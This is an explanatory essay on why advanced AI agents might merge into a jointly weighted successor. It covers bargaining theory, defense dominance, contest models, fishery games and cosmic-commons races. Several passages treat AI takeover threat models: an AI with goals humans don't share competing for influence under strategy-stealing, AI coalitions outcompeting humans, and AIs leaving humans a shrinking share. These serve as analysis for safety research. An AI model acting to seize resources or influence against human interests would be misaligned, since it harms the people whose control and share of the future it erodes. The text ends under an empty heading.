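# What advanced agents would gain by merging, apart from avoiding conflict

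## What does it mean for advanced agents to merge, and why is avoiding conflict seen as the main reason?

Agents merge when they hand their resources to one successor agent that pursues an agreed weighted combination of their goals. The idea comes from discussions of what would happen if very capable AI systems with different goals had to share a world. They could fight, trade, keep to themselves or build a common successor. The usual argument for merging is that war uses up resources, and merged agents have nobody left to fight. If that is the main reason to merge, merging should lose most of its appeal where agents gain nothing by attacking. But rivals can also waste a lot of resources without ever attacking each other, and merging might prevent that waste too.

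### Agents, goals and weights

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. A utility function represents those goals by assigning each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. Economists call this total the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. Real systems may not have a utility function or do these calculations, but the theory of merger assumes only that advanced systems behave roughly as if they did.

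Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an early mailing list on superintelligence, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two corporations in the same position, which can either trade or merge and face different overheads in each case. For the AIs, merging would mean building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their two utility functions, and then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The two originals check the newcomer during construction, to be sure that it will pursue the agreed goal. For any outcome *x*, the merged agent's utility is

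$$U_{merged}(x) = w\,U_A(x) + (1-w)\,U_B(x)$$

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on agent A's goals. The two agents settle *w* by bargaining.

Suppose A wants computing power and B wants living worlds left alone, and they have one planet to decide about.

| Use of the planet | A's utility | B's utility | Merged, *w* = 0.5 | Merged, *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it into computers | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
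| Leave it wild | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, the merged agent leaves the planet wild. With a weight of 0.6 on A's goals, it builds the computers, and the switch comes at 7/13, or about 0.54. Any single decision will disappoint one side, but the merged agent can compromise across several. If there is also a moon that A would slightly prefer to mine (3 against 2) and B would much prefer to leave alone (1 against 8), the merged agent at *w* = 0.6 builds on the planet and spares the moon, which gives A 12 in total and B 10. The reverse would have given A only 7 and still given B 10. The merged agent gives each side its way where that side gains most relative to what the other loses.

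Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change what an agent does, but it would make that function count ten times as much in the sum, so the agents have to agree on the scale of each function as well as the weights. A goal's weight also isn't its share of the resources. If each extra unit of resources serves either goal as well as the last one did, the merged agent will put everything into the goal with the higher weighted return. If returns diminish, it will divide the resources. For instance, if each goal's utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, a weight of 0.6 gives A's goals about 69% of the total. Agents that want a guaranteed split would have to work out which weight produces it, or write the split into the merged agent's goals.

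The agents also have to merge their beliefs. Dai added that the successor would use a linear combination of the two agents' priors, the probabilities each held before seeing any evidence. For minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves, Dai suggested that each adopt the same combined utility function. This should work as well as merging if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change.

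Dai thought this might lead any society of AIs to merge voluntarily into a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A singleton could also form without a merger, if one agent conquered the others or, in Bostrom's broad sense, if a population came to share the same values. And a merger doesn't always produce a singleton, since nine agents remain if two out of ten combine.

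### What a war leaves to bargain over

The case for merging to avoid war is based on reasoning about states. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the observation that both sides always lose something by fighting. However a war ends, both would have been better off reaching the same result without it. So before a war starts, there should be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and explaining the war requires identifying what stops them from finding or keeping that deal.

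A little arithmetic shows how much room there is. Let A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both do better under any settlement that gives A a share *s* with

$$p - a < s < p + b$$

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total that war would destroy. If A has a 70% chance of winning and each side would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. A settlement that matches the expected division, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, leaves each of them 0.1 better off. Because war is destructive, even a dispute over a prize of fixed size is not constant-sum, meaning that one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

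Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. They have private information about their own strength and resolve, along with an incentive to exaggerate. And they may be unable to commit themselves, because one side would gain by breaking the deal later. (Some prizes might also be impossible to divide, though Fearon thought this explained little, since states can usually make side payments.)

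Merging appeals to people mainly as a solution to the commitment problem. Suppose A and B agree to draw lots instead of fighting a war, with a 70% chance for A, and A loses the draw. Nothing stops A from attacking anyway, and the attack is still worth 0.6 to it. B can foresee this, so the deal collapses. If both have already transferred everything to a common successor whose weights reflect each side's odds of winning the war, no separate A remains to break the agreement. The problem of private information is harder to solve, because the agents have to agree on the odds before they can agree on the weights.

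The losses from conflict include arms spending as well as battle damage. Bostrom pointed out that arms races are expensive even when no war follows.

### Defense dominance and the argument against merging

Defense dominance means that an agent that tried to take or destroy what another agent holds would lose more than it gained. In the notation above, if the prize is what B already holds, defense dominates when *a* is larger than *p*, because an attack then has negative expected value. An attacker with a 5% chance of success and losses worth 0.3 of the prize expects a net loss of 0.25 of the prize. It can't get anything from B by threatening to attack, because B knows it wouldn't follow through. War would still be ruinous if anybody started one, but the expected loss from conflict is low because nobody has a reason to start.

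Whether advanced AIs would live under this condition is an open question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The polarity problem* treats it as a matter of timing. In its model, a first AI can attack a second one that is behind it in development, and the attack permanently disempowers the second AI unless it has already put up a defense. One AI ends up alone if an attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time it needs to build a defense. With an average lag of 60 units of time, attacks that take 6 and defenses that take 3, a single survivor is almost certain. With an average lag of 15, attacks that take 30 and defenses that take 3, the probability drops to about 0.003.

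They tentatively thought the conditions that favor the attacker were more likely to hold. Part of their evidence came from computer security. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack succeeds. A defender is safe only if it can find and repair nearly all the flaws, so defense may gain the advantage as both sides devote more resources to the search. This is some reason to expect defense to do better among rich, mature agents than among new ones, but it relies on one kind of conflict, and the model assumes that a completed defense never fails.

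Grant defense dominance anyway. The argument against merging then runs as follows:

1. What agents save by merging is mainly the cost of conflict.
2. Where defense dominates, the expected cost of conflict is small, because nobody gains by attacking.
3. Merging has costs of its own, and a small saving would not cover them.
4. So where defense dominates, advanced agents will stay separate.

The third premise is usually unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. If merging had no drawbacks, agents would do it for any saving, however small.

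Nobody seems to have set the argument out in this form. Its parts are mostly implicit and scattered across different writers. The first premise is nearly explicit in Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. *Values handshakes* (2021), an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, quotes the essay to explain its subject, a deal in which superintelligences with different goals agree on a compromise. Alexander imagined one AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another, built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy, that wants thumbtacks. They meet in the middle and might be tempted to fight. Alexander argues against fighting because they would risk losing everything, war would waste resources (including those that go into military buildup instead of paperclips), and even the winner could end up weakened. All of these are harms of conflict, so a reader who knew only this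 passage could fairly conclude that two AIs safe behind strong defenses would have little reason to make a deal.

Dai came close to the same premise in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would use law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law would protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace. But the 2008 message had a wider motive. Its two AIs, like its two corporations, want to cooperate for mutual gain, and it contains no mention of war. The original proposal therefore does not support the first premise.

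Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein linked the number of surviving AIs to the balance between attack and defense, a claim related to the second premise but not identical to it. An AI that can defend itself will survive as a separate agent if it wants to. Whether it wants to depends on what else it could gain by merging.

### Bostrom's wider list of gains

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a longer list of such gains. In chapter 11, under the heading "Unification by treaty", Bostrom considers what several powers that already have machine superintelligence might gain from collaborating. The list starts with avoiding wars and arms races. The powers could also settle and harvest the resources of space at the pace that is best for all of them together. They could coordinate work on more advanced machine intelligence, so that nobody rushes and everyone has time to vet new designs thoroughly. They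 could postpone other developments that might pose existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or permanent ruin. They could enforce the same rules everywhere, including a guaranteed standard of living (which Bostrom thought would require some form of population control) and protection against the abuse of digital and biological minds. Lastly, some agents have goals that limited resources would nearly satisfy, and they would prefer a guaranteed share of the future to an all-or-nothing gamble.

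Bostrom's 2005 note already had a similar list. Besides arms races, it included a race to colonize space that would use up the cosmic commons, the unowned matter and energy that the first to arrive can claim. It also listed extreme inequality after one party's technological breakthrough, and evolutionary pressures that might push a competitive population toward a terrible outcome.

So the first premise leaves out a good deal, at least in theory. How much is harder to say, because Bostrom wrote only that the gains may be large, without estimating them. Several of the gains also overlap with avoiding conflict. Powers might rush new AI designs because they fear what a rival could do to them with a better one, and the same chapter describes how a second technological leap could give one power a decisive advantage even after a period of balance. If fear of attack drives the rush, reliable defenses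 would slow it, and the gain from joint vetting would shrink along with the damage war could do. The pace of space settlement seems different, because two agents that could never harm each other might still hurry to reach the same unclaimed star.

Bostrom was also writing about treaties, under which each power keeps its own goals and holdings. Strongly enforced treaties differ less from mergers, since Bostrom argued that an agency able to enforce treaties on rivals in matters of vital security would in effect have to be a singleton. But weaker arrangements might be enough for some items on the list.

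### Two baselines

This makes it necessary to say what merger is an improvement on. The gain from merging is a difference,

$$\text{gain} = V_{merged} - V_{baseline}$$

where *V* stands for how much the agents achieve in total, measured on one common scale such as resources put to use for their goals. One possible baseline is no coordination at all, with each agent doing the best it can for itself while expecting the others to do the same. The other is the best set of agreements that separate agents could make and keep.

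The gain from merging can depend on what merging is compared with. In the earlier example, a war over a prize worth 1 destroys 0.2 of it. Merging gains 0.2 compared with no coordination, but nothing compared with a peaceful settlement that takes no resources to uphold, because the settlement already saves that 0.2. If the settlement needs inspectors and guards that use up 0.03 of the prize, merging gains 0.03, minus whatever the merger itself uses up. So even the standard case for merging to avoid war depends on agreements being unreliable or taking resources to uphold.

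An agent deciding whether to merge should use the second baseline, because merging only requires it to give up the best alternative it really had. The first baseline measures the total at stake in coordination of any kind, which can be enormous even when the gain from merging in particular is slight. For example, a race for unclaimed stars might waste half of what the racers own, but that waste would be no reason to merge if they could agree on a boundary and trust each other to respect it.

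## If no one can profit from attack, is anything left to gain?

Agents gain nothing by merging if their combined total can't change. Suppose A and B are settling an asteroid belt that holds 100 units of useful material. Neither can take what the other has claimed, but each can either work at a steady pace or hurry to stake its claims first. The table compares a case where hurrying uses up no material with one where it uses up 5 units of the hurrying agent's material.

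| | Hurrying is free | Hurrying uses up 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hurries | A 50, B 50, total 100 | A 50, B 50, total 100 |
| Only A hurries | A 60, B 40, total 100 | A 55, B 40, total 95 |
| Only B hurries | A 40, B 60, total 100 | A 40, B 55, total 95 |
| Both hurry | A 50, B 50, total 100 | A 45, B 45, total 90 |

In both cases each agent does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. When hurrying uses up no units, they get 50 each, and a merged agent would have the same 100. When hurrying does use up units, they get 45 each, and a merger would save 10. Neither agent attacks in either case. Defense dominance removes one way of losing part of the total, but it doesn't make the total constant.

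The general rule is easy to prove. A situation is constant-sum if the two utility functions can be scaled so that, for every possible outcome *x*,

$$U_A(x) + U_B(x) = K$$

where *K* is always the same number. Gambles obey the same rule, since the average of a constant is that constant. Anything a merger gave A beyond what A could expect without it would therefore come out of B's utility, and B would refuse. This is true whether the baseline is no coordination or the best available agreements. If two agents both gain by merging, their situation can't have been constant-sum.

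A fixed stock of resources doesn't guarantee that the sum of the agents' utilities is constant. In the earlier example of the planet and the moon, the agents wanted different things from the same resources, and one compromise made A better off without making B worse off. Risk can also change the sum. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of ending up with all 100 units, and each one's utility is the square root of what it gets. The gamble gives each an expected utility of 5, while an even split would give each about 7.1. Dividing a fixed stock is constant-sum only if the agents value the hundredth unit as much as the first, value the same units equally and don't care what the other does with its share.

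### Gaining at an outsider's expense

When three or more agents share a fixed total, some of them can gain by merging because they can take from the rest. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* that they can take a great deal. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of zero or more, and the shares always add up to 1. Taylor's games are also symmetric, which means that players who swapped actions would swap shares.

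One of Taylor's proofs uses a game in which the players who choose the most popular action share the whole prize. Suppose there are five players and 100 possible actions. If all five act separately and use the same strategy, each can expect a fifth of the prize. If three of them merge and secretly pick one action at random, each outsider has a 1% chance of matching it, and would then get at most a quarter of the prize. The two outsiders together can expect at most 0.5%, so the merged players' expected share rises from 60% to at least 99.5%.

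Agents that merge can take from outsiders without attacking them, even though the merger adds nothing to the total available to everyone. This gives some agents a reason to merge against others, who then have a reason to merge too or ask to join. Once everyone has joined, no outsiders are left to take from, and the only remaining gains are those that increase the total.

### Copying a rival's strategy

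Taylor also proved a more reassuring result, on which Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, built an argument about the long-run future. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a case where an AI with goals humans don't share controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, all 100 parties should expect equal shares, so the humans should end up with 99% of the influence over the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one that wins it about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that the humans can decide later what to do with it.

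The last step of the argument works only if the total is fixed. Symmetry guarantees just that the 100 parties do equally well. If the strategy they all copy destroys half of what they are competing for, each party gets 0.5%, and the humans have 49.5% of the original total instead of 99%, even though each of them does as well as the AI.

Christiano had two reasons to think the total would be nearly fixed. First, what can eventually be achieved depends mostly on distant stars, which nobody can yet influence. Settling space sooner would bring more of them within reach, but human decisions might shift the start by only decades, and the relevant astronomical changes take billions of years. Second, Christiano expected agents with different goals to reach efficient outcomes eventually, since they would all agree to change an inefficient one. This assumes that agents will somehow remove the waste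 a merger is supposed to remove. Christiano acknowledged that bargaining could fail, and thought strategy-stealing was not really true but close enough to be a useful default.

One of the eleven ways Christiano listed that the assumption could fail involves merging itself. AIs whose goals are easy to write down might pool their resources behind an explicit compromise and become very efficient, while humans would have to work out how to govern whatever they owned jointly. Humans then couldn't form 99 coalitions as effective as the AIs' one. Christiano didn't expect this to be a large problem, because humans could hold lotteries to concentrate influence, or divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly and negotiate over their use later. The AIs' advantage also can't exceed the efficiency they gain by combining, which depends on how far the world is from being constant-sum.

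### Is the long-run future close to constant-sum?

In spring 2026, on a page of short posts on LessWrong, Dai objected that people in AI safety keep relying on strategy-stealing even though the world is obviously not zero-sum (constant-sum with a total of zero), and technological races in particular are not. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended the narrower claim that once people can reliably give AIs the goals they intend, the situation should be mostly constant-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the very long run, because such people want long-run resources, and the supply of those is roughly fixed. Greenblatt allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached.

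Dai answered with three reasons that competition between agents might not be constant-sum. Agents racing for the cosmic commons could burn part of it to get a larger share, though Greenblatt doubted that they would burn much. Large wars could also destroy part of it, and that possibility matters even if no war breaks out, because only some agents can credibly threaten mutual destruction. Finally, black holes might let an agent with twice as much matter get more than twice as much value. Strong defenses would deal with most of the danger from war, but they wouldn't stop a race for unclaimed matter or combine matter that separate agents already own.

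Greenblatt also expected agents to negotiate their way out of a wasteful race quite easily, since few of them would want to burn resources for its own sake. Dai replied that strategy-stealing fails even if negotiation is easy, because the more reckless side can get better terms by making threats that the more cautious side can't copy. Dai seems right about that. But Greenblatt's point matters more to the question of merging, because if separate agents can easily negotiate to avoid waste, that waste gives them no reason to merge, however far the game is from constant-sum.

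### A game that wastes nothing

Dai had opened the exchange with a small game that illustrates this. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and they value the possible results differently.

| Result | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same options, but now pressing the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning, with no risk that both lose.

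We can solve the game by starting with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing gives A a 60% chance of a result worth 2, which comes to 1.2. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2 for certain, so A surrenders.

The combined value in this game ranges from 0, when both players lose, to 5, when B wins, so the game is far from constant-sum. The players still reach the result worth 5 without any agreement, and nobody presses the button. B already has its best possible result, so any change that helped A would hurt B. Merging therefore could not make both of them better off, and the gain from it is zero even compared with no coordination.

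This result depends on how much A minds losing. If B's victory were worth 1.5 to A instead of 2, surrendering would be worth less to A than pressing, so A would press. A's expected payoff would then be 1.8 and B's would be zero, with a 40% chance that both lose. A fair coin toss to decide the winner would be worth 2.25 to A and 1.5 to B, so a merger, or any other way of binding both players to the toss, would help them both. The game was far from constant-sum both before and after this change, so a departure from constant-sum isn't enough to show that merging would help. The departure must also lead the separate agents to a result that all of them would have liked to avoid.

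### Waste and disadvantage

A does poorly in Dai's original game because mutual ruin would be worse for it than B's victory. In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished this kind of disadvantage from waste. Some competition is negative-sum, meaning it leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. Carlsmith's examples were arms races and a race to colonize the universe that uses up much of what the racers want. All the parties would like such a race to end, and Carlsmith was hopeful that they could often coordinate to end it. But competition can also put some values at an inherent disadvantage without wasting anything, and then the winners have no reason to want it to stop.

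Carlsmith's most extreme case was an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would regret losing that material, so it has something to gain from a deal to slow down. The locust-like agent would have no such regret, because it wanted to burn the galaxy. More ordinary disadvantages include refusing to lie, having fragile humans to protect and stopping to reflect before acting.

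*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a formal example in which AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that leave more for humans grow more slowly. If any AI with resources cares too little about humans, the human share drops to a fixed basic level or below. AIs that all cared somewhat about humans could gain by agreeing to leave humans more, but an AI that didn't care would have no reason to join on those terms.

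Merging can't remove an inherent disadvantage, because the disadvantaged agent will get worse terms in the merger. Suppose A wants to leave half of every star system wild, B wants to turn everything into more ships, and without a merger B would end up with 90% of the remaining stars. B will reject any merger that serves its goals less well than those stars would. Merging may still save fuel or avoid duplicated work, and the two can bargain over the savings. But A can't get B to give up its lead merely by pointing out that the competition is bad for A's values. In the same talk, Carlsmith suggested that the best futures would probably require someone to constrain competition from locust-like agents, but warned that this much control could itself be dangerous.

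### What strong defenses protect

If strong defenses alone could relieve competitive pressure, separate agents might need neither a merger nor an agreement. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argued that in principle they could. He described three conditions, any of which might prevent what he called an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers enforce similar limits. And with a strong enough defensive advantage, each group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

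Assadi used this to derive a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that nothing else could prevent one. The bound is the probability of no world government, times the probability of no strong coordination either, times the probability that defense has no strong advantage given that the first two are missing. For instance, probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% would give a bound of 21%. If defense were certain to have a strong advantage, the bound would be zero regardless of the other two conditions. A merger of all the major powers would be something like a world government, and on this reasoning strong defenses would make it unnecessary.

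Assadi's historical example was the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farming supports more people on the same land than hunting and gathering does, and farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers from fertile land on the major continents, even though early farmers were less well fed and had more disease. The Andamanese kept their way of life because, for a long time, no farming society had ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way. Assadi cautioned that it is unclear whether future technology will favor defense, and that groups might also have to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future.

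The example also shows the limit of the argument. Isolation protected the islands the Andamanese already lived on, but it gave them no influence over the continents, which the farmers filled. Strong defenses help protect what an agent already owns, but an agent that wants some of what nobody owns yet still has to get there before its rivals. In one of Assadi's own scenarios, agents that spend everything on claiming more of space gradually crowd out those that want to use it for something else. He argues that an agent can ignore competitors only if doing so doesn't mean giving up the chance to shape what comes next. While there is a lot left to claim, it may well mean that.

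In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt put the chance that space favors defense in most respects at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locust-like agents unconstrained would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The comment also listed a race to launch space probes as a separate danger, because it could disadvantage agents that want to reflect before launching. Greenblatt used "defense dominance" to mean roughly that whoever reaches resources first can keep them with little effort. This protects owners, but it also makes arriving first more valuable, since latecomers can't take the resources by force. Strong defenses could therefore intensify a race for unclaimed resources.

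An agent that stays out of the race for unclaimed resources may eventually lose its safety as well as its share of them, because a defense that holds against a rival of equal size may fail once that rival has claimed a thousand more stars. If defenses hold however unequal the holdings become, the agent loses only its share. Either way, the pressure to race ends once every reachable galaxy has an owner, so agents that merge after that no longer save anything by ending the race.

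## How much would a race for unclaimed resources waste?

In the asteroid example, two agents that hurried used up 10 of the belt's 100 units, but only because the example assumed that each spent 5 units on hurrying. Real agents would choose how much to spend, and they would spend more if spending did more to get them there first. Economists model this choice as a contest, in which each rival spends resources to raise its share of a prize and nobody gets the spending back.

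### What rivals spend on a prize

Let *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If rival *i* spends an amount *x*ᵢ, its share of the prize is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{x_1^r + \dots + x_n^r}$$

The exponent *r* measures the decisiveness of the contest. When *r* is 0, everyone gets an equal share regardless of spending, and when *r* is 1, shares are proportional to spending. An agent that spends twice as much as its only rival gets 67% of the prize if *r* is 1, 51.7% if *r* is 0.1 and 50.2% if *r* is 0.01.

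Each rival keeps its share of *V* minus what it spent, so it goes on spending until one more unit would win back exactly one unit of the prize. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$V\,\frac{r\,x_i^{\,r-1}\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^r}{\left(\sum_j x_j^r\right)^2} = 1$$

Equal rivals all end up spending the same amount *x*, which reduces the left side to *Vr*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*). Each rival's spending and the total are therefore

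$$x = \frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}\,V \qquad\qquad nx = \frac{r(n-1)}{n}\,V$$

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives this result for values of *r* up to 1. If *r* is 1, two rivals waste half of the prize's value and ten waste 90% of it. Each rival spends less as their number grows, but the total rises towards *rV*. More agents may also join, until racing gains them no more than whatever else they could do. If the prize is worth 100, *r* is 1 and an agent could gain 1 elsewhere, ten agents will race. Together they will waste 90 and keep 1 each.

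The formula fails when *r* is high. With two rivals and *r* above 2, it has each spending more than its half of the prize is worth, and each would do better to stay out. But if one stayed out, the other could take the whole prize for almost nothing, so staying out can't be the answer either. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) proves that the rivals then choose their spending at random, and that on average they spend no more than the prize is worth.

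### Dai's two galaxies

Dai used this model with *r* = 1 to answer Greenblatt's doubt that racers for the cosmic commons would burn much of it. Two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they own. If A burns *c*_A and B burns *c*_B, A finishes with

$$U_A = (0.5 - c_A) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

Each player does best to burn 0.25 galaxies, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. Of the two galaxies available at the start, one and a half remain, so the players have burned a quarter of the total.

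The same calculation with smaller values of *r* gives very different losses.

| Decisiveness *r* | Each player burns | Each finishes with | Share of both galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.25% |

A merged agent could claim the second galaxy using almost no resources, so the last column is also roughly what merging would gain compared with no coordination. The figure of a quarter in Dai's example comes from the choice of *r*, and people who disagree about waste in space mostly disagree about which row of the table is closest to the truth.

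The waste also depends on the size of the prize, because racers can burn only what they own. Suppose A and B were competing for 100 galaxies instead of one. With *r* at 1, each would like to burn 25 galaxies but has only half of one, so it burns that half. The race then destroys one galaxy out of 101, or about 1%. When the prize is much larger than the racers' holdings, they can waste a large share of the total only if they keep burning what they win to reach more.

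Merging would end this waste only if nearly all the racers joined. Suppose ten equal agents race with *r* at 1, so that each keeps 1% of the prize after its spending. If two of them merge and act as one, nine contestants remain, and each keeps 1/81 of the prize, about 1.2%. The merged pair used to keep 2% between them, so they lose by merging. At least eight of the ten would have to merge to do better together than they did separately. In Taylor's games, merged agents could take almost everything from outsiders. Here the outsiders benefit, because the merged agents cut their spending and the outsiders pick up some of what they give up, so each agent would like the others to merge without it.

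### A shared stock that regrows

Contest models deal with things that somebody will end up owning. Agents can also waste a resource that they all draw on and nobody can fence off. The standard model of this comes from fishing disputes between countries. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, had two countries fish the same stock year after year, each aware that its catch would affect how many fish were left for both. If the stock is *y* and the countries catch *q*₁ and *q*₂, next year's stock is

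$$y_{next} = (y - q_1 - q_2)^{\alpha}$$

with *α* between 0 and 1, on a scale where a stock that nobody fishes settles at 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its catch, and it multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor *δ*, which is below 1 if it prefers to have things sooner.

*Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) restates the solution with proofs. Two rival countries each catch a fraction (1 − *αδ*)/(2 − *αδ*) of the stock every year. If they manage it jointly, each catches (1 − *αδ*)/2. Rivals take more because when one country leaves a fish in the sea, the other will catch some of its offspring.

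With *α* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9, rivals take 71% of the fish each year and joint managers take 55%. The rivals' stock settles at 0.29 and the joint managers' at 0.45. The rivals take a larger fraction of a much smaller stock, so each catches about 0.103 a year, 17% less than the 0.124 each would catch under joint management.

The loss can be total if the stock grows by a constant percentage instead. *Fishing is not an easy game* (Da Costa, 2025) works through this case. With a discount factor of 0.9, joint managers let the stock grow as long as the fish they leave increase by more than 11% per period. Two rivals need an increase of more than 22%, and below that they fish the species to extinction. A stock that could grow by 15% per period would therefore expand forever under joint management and disappear under rivalry. More rivals make things worse, and in a later model that the paper reviews,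 the share of fish left in the sea approaches zero as the number of rivals grows. With several species and only a few fishers, though, rivalry can sometimes preserve more species than cooperation, for instance by reducing the number of top predators.

Da Costa also cites Myers and Worm, who estimated in 2003 that the total mass of the world's predatory fish had fallen to about 10% of its level before industrial fishing. The 90% decline doesn't measure the value destroyed by rivalry, because even well-managed fishing reduces the stock, to 45% in the example above, and people ate the fish they caught. Still, 10% is lower than the stock falls even under rivalry in that example, and countries had been negotiating over the problem since at least the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

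Masoudi and Santugini's version also covers a stock that doesn't regrow, such as stars, by setting *α* to 1. With *δ* = 0.9, two rivals sharing the stock will use up 18% of what is left in each period, compared with 10% under joint management. They use it too soon because neither can save any of it for itself. Strong defenses would prevent this waste, since an agent that can keep others away from its own share can use it as slowly as it likes. But they wouldn't prevent the waste in Dai's example, which happens before anyone owns the prize.

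### What selection favors at the frontier

If winners do keep using up what they win, a long race may change which kinds of agents compete in it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled colonists who send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces claims to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. The colonists vary in what they want, make their own decisions and pass their habits on to their descendants. Hanson assumed that colonization goes on long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the very front of the expansion behave, whatever the first colonists were like.

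Suppose each oasis at the front launches enough seeds for two of them, on average, to survive the trip and found new colonies. Some colonists could then trade that surplus for speed, by launching sooner with fewer seeds or by aiming for stars farther away. They would pull ahead of the others, and eventually they and their descendants would be the front. The same thing would happen again as long as any surplus was left. Let *N* be the number of seeds an oasis launches and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive. The front stops getting faster only when

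$$\frac{N}{A} = 1$$

and each oasis founds, on average, a single new one. Everything a colony at the front sends out goes into replacing itself one step farther away.

Hanson worked out how much such colonists would spend on sturdier seeds. Suppose seeds face a constant risk per light-year, and only one in a trillion arrives. If a new design halved the risk, one in a million would arrive, so colonists would be willing to spend a million times as much on each seed, and any who weren't would fall behind.

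When finitely many rivals each choose a fixed level of spending to maximize their own payoffs, they always spend less in total than the prize is worth. But Leininger notes in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that their spending can equal the prize's full value if evolution shapes their behavior. Evolution favors agents that get ahead of their rivals, even if they become poorer in the process. In Dai's example, suppose A cares only about the gap between its own final holdings and B's. Any part of the second galaxy that A wins then counts twice, because A gains it and B doesn't. If B reasons the same way, each burns 0.5 instead of 0.25, so both use up everything they started with and half of the total is gone.

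Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that are slow to extract. Those who fall behind try to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson was partly trying to explain why the universe looks empty, and in his model a region that colonists have passed through can still contain vast unused resources.

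Hanson's model identifies a pressure to burn resources but doesn't estimate what fraction colonists would burn. He left growth, the resources used in launches and the losses of seeds in a general form, without the astronomical data needed for an estimate. Colonists could burn most of a galaxy or a tiny part of it, depending on how much of it is easy to burn.

Hanson's 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it. The race continues anyway, because the colonists are after empty oases. But strong defenses would let a few colonists stay behind at each oasis, repel later arrivals indefinitely and develop whatever the race has left. Leaving them there takes only a tiny fraction of the oasis's resources, so selection works only weakly against it, and Hanson thought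 some would probably stay. Regions behind the front could then become lively and full instead of dead. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that the essay's assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### How much speed costs

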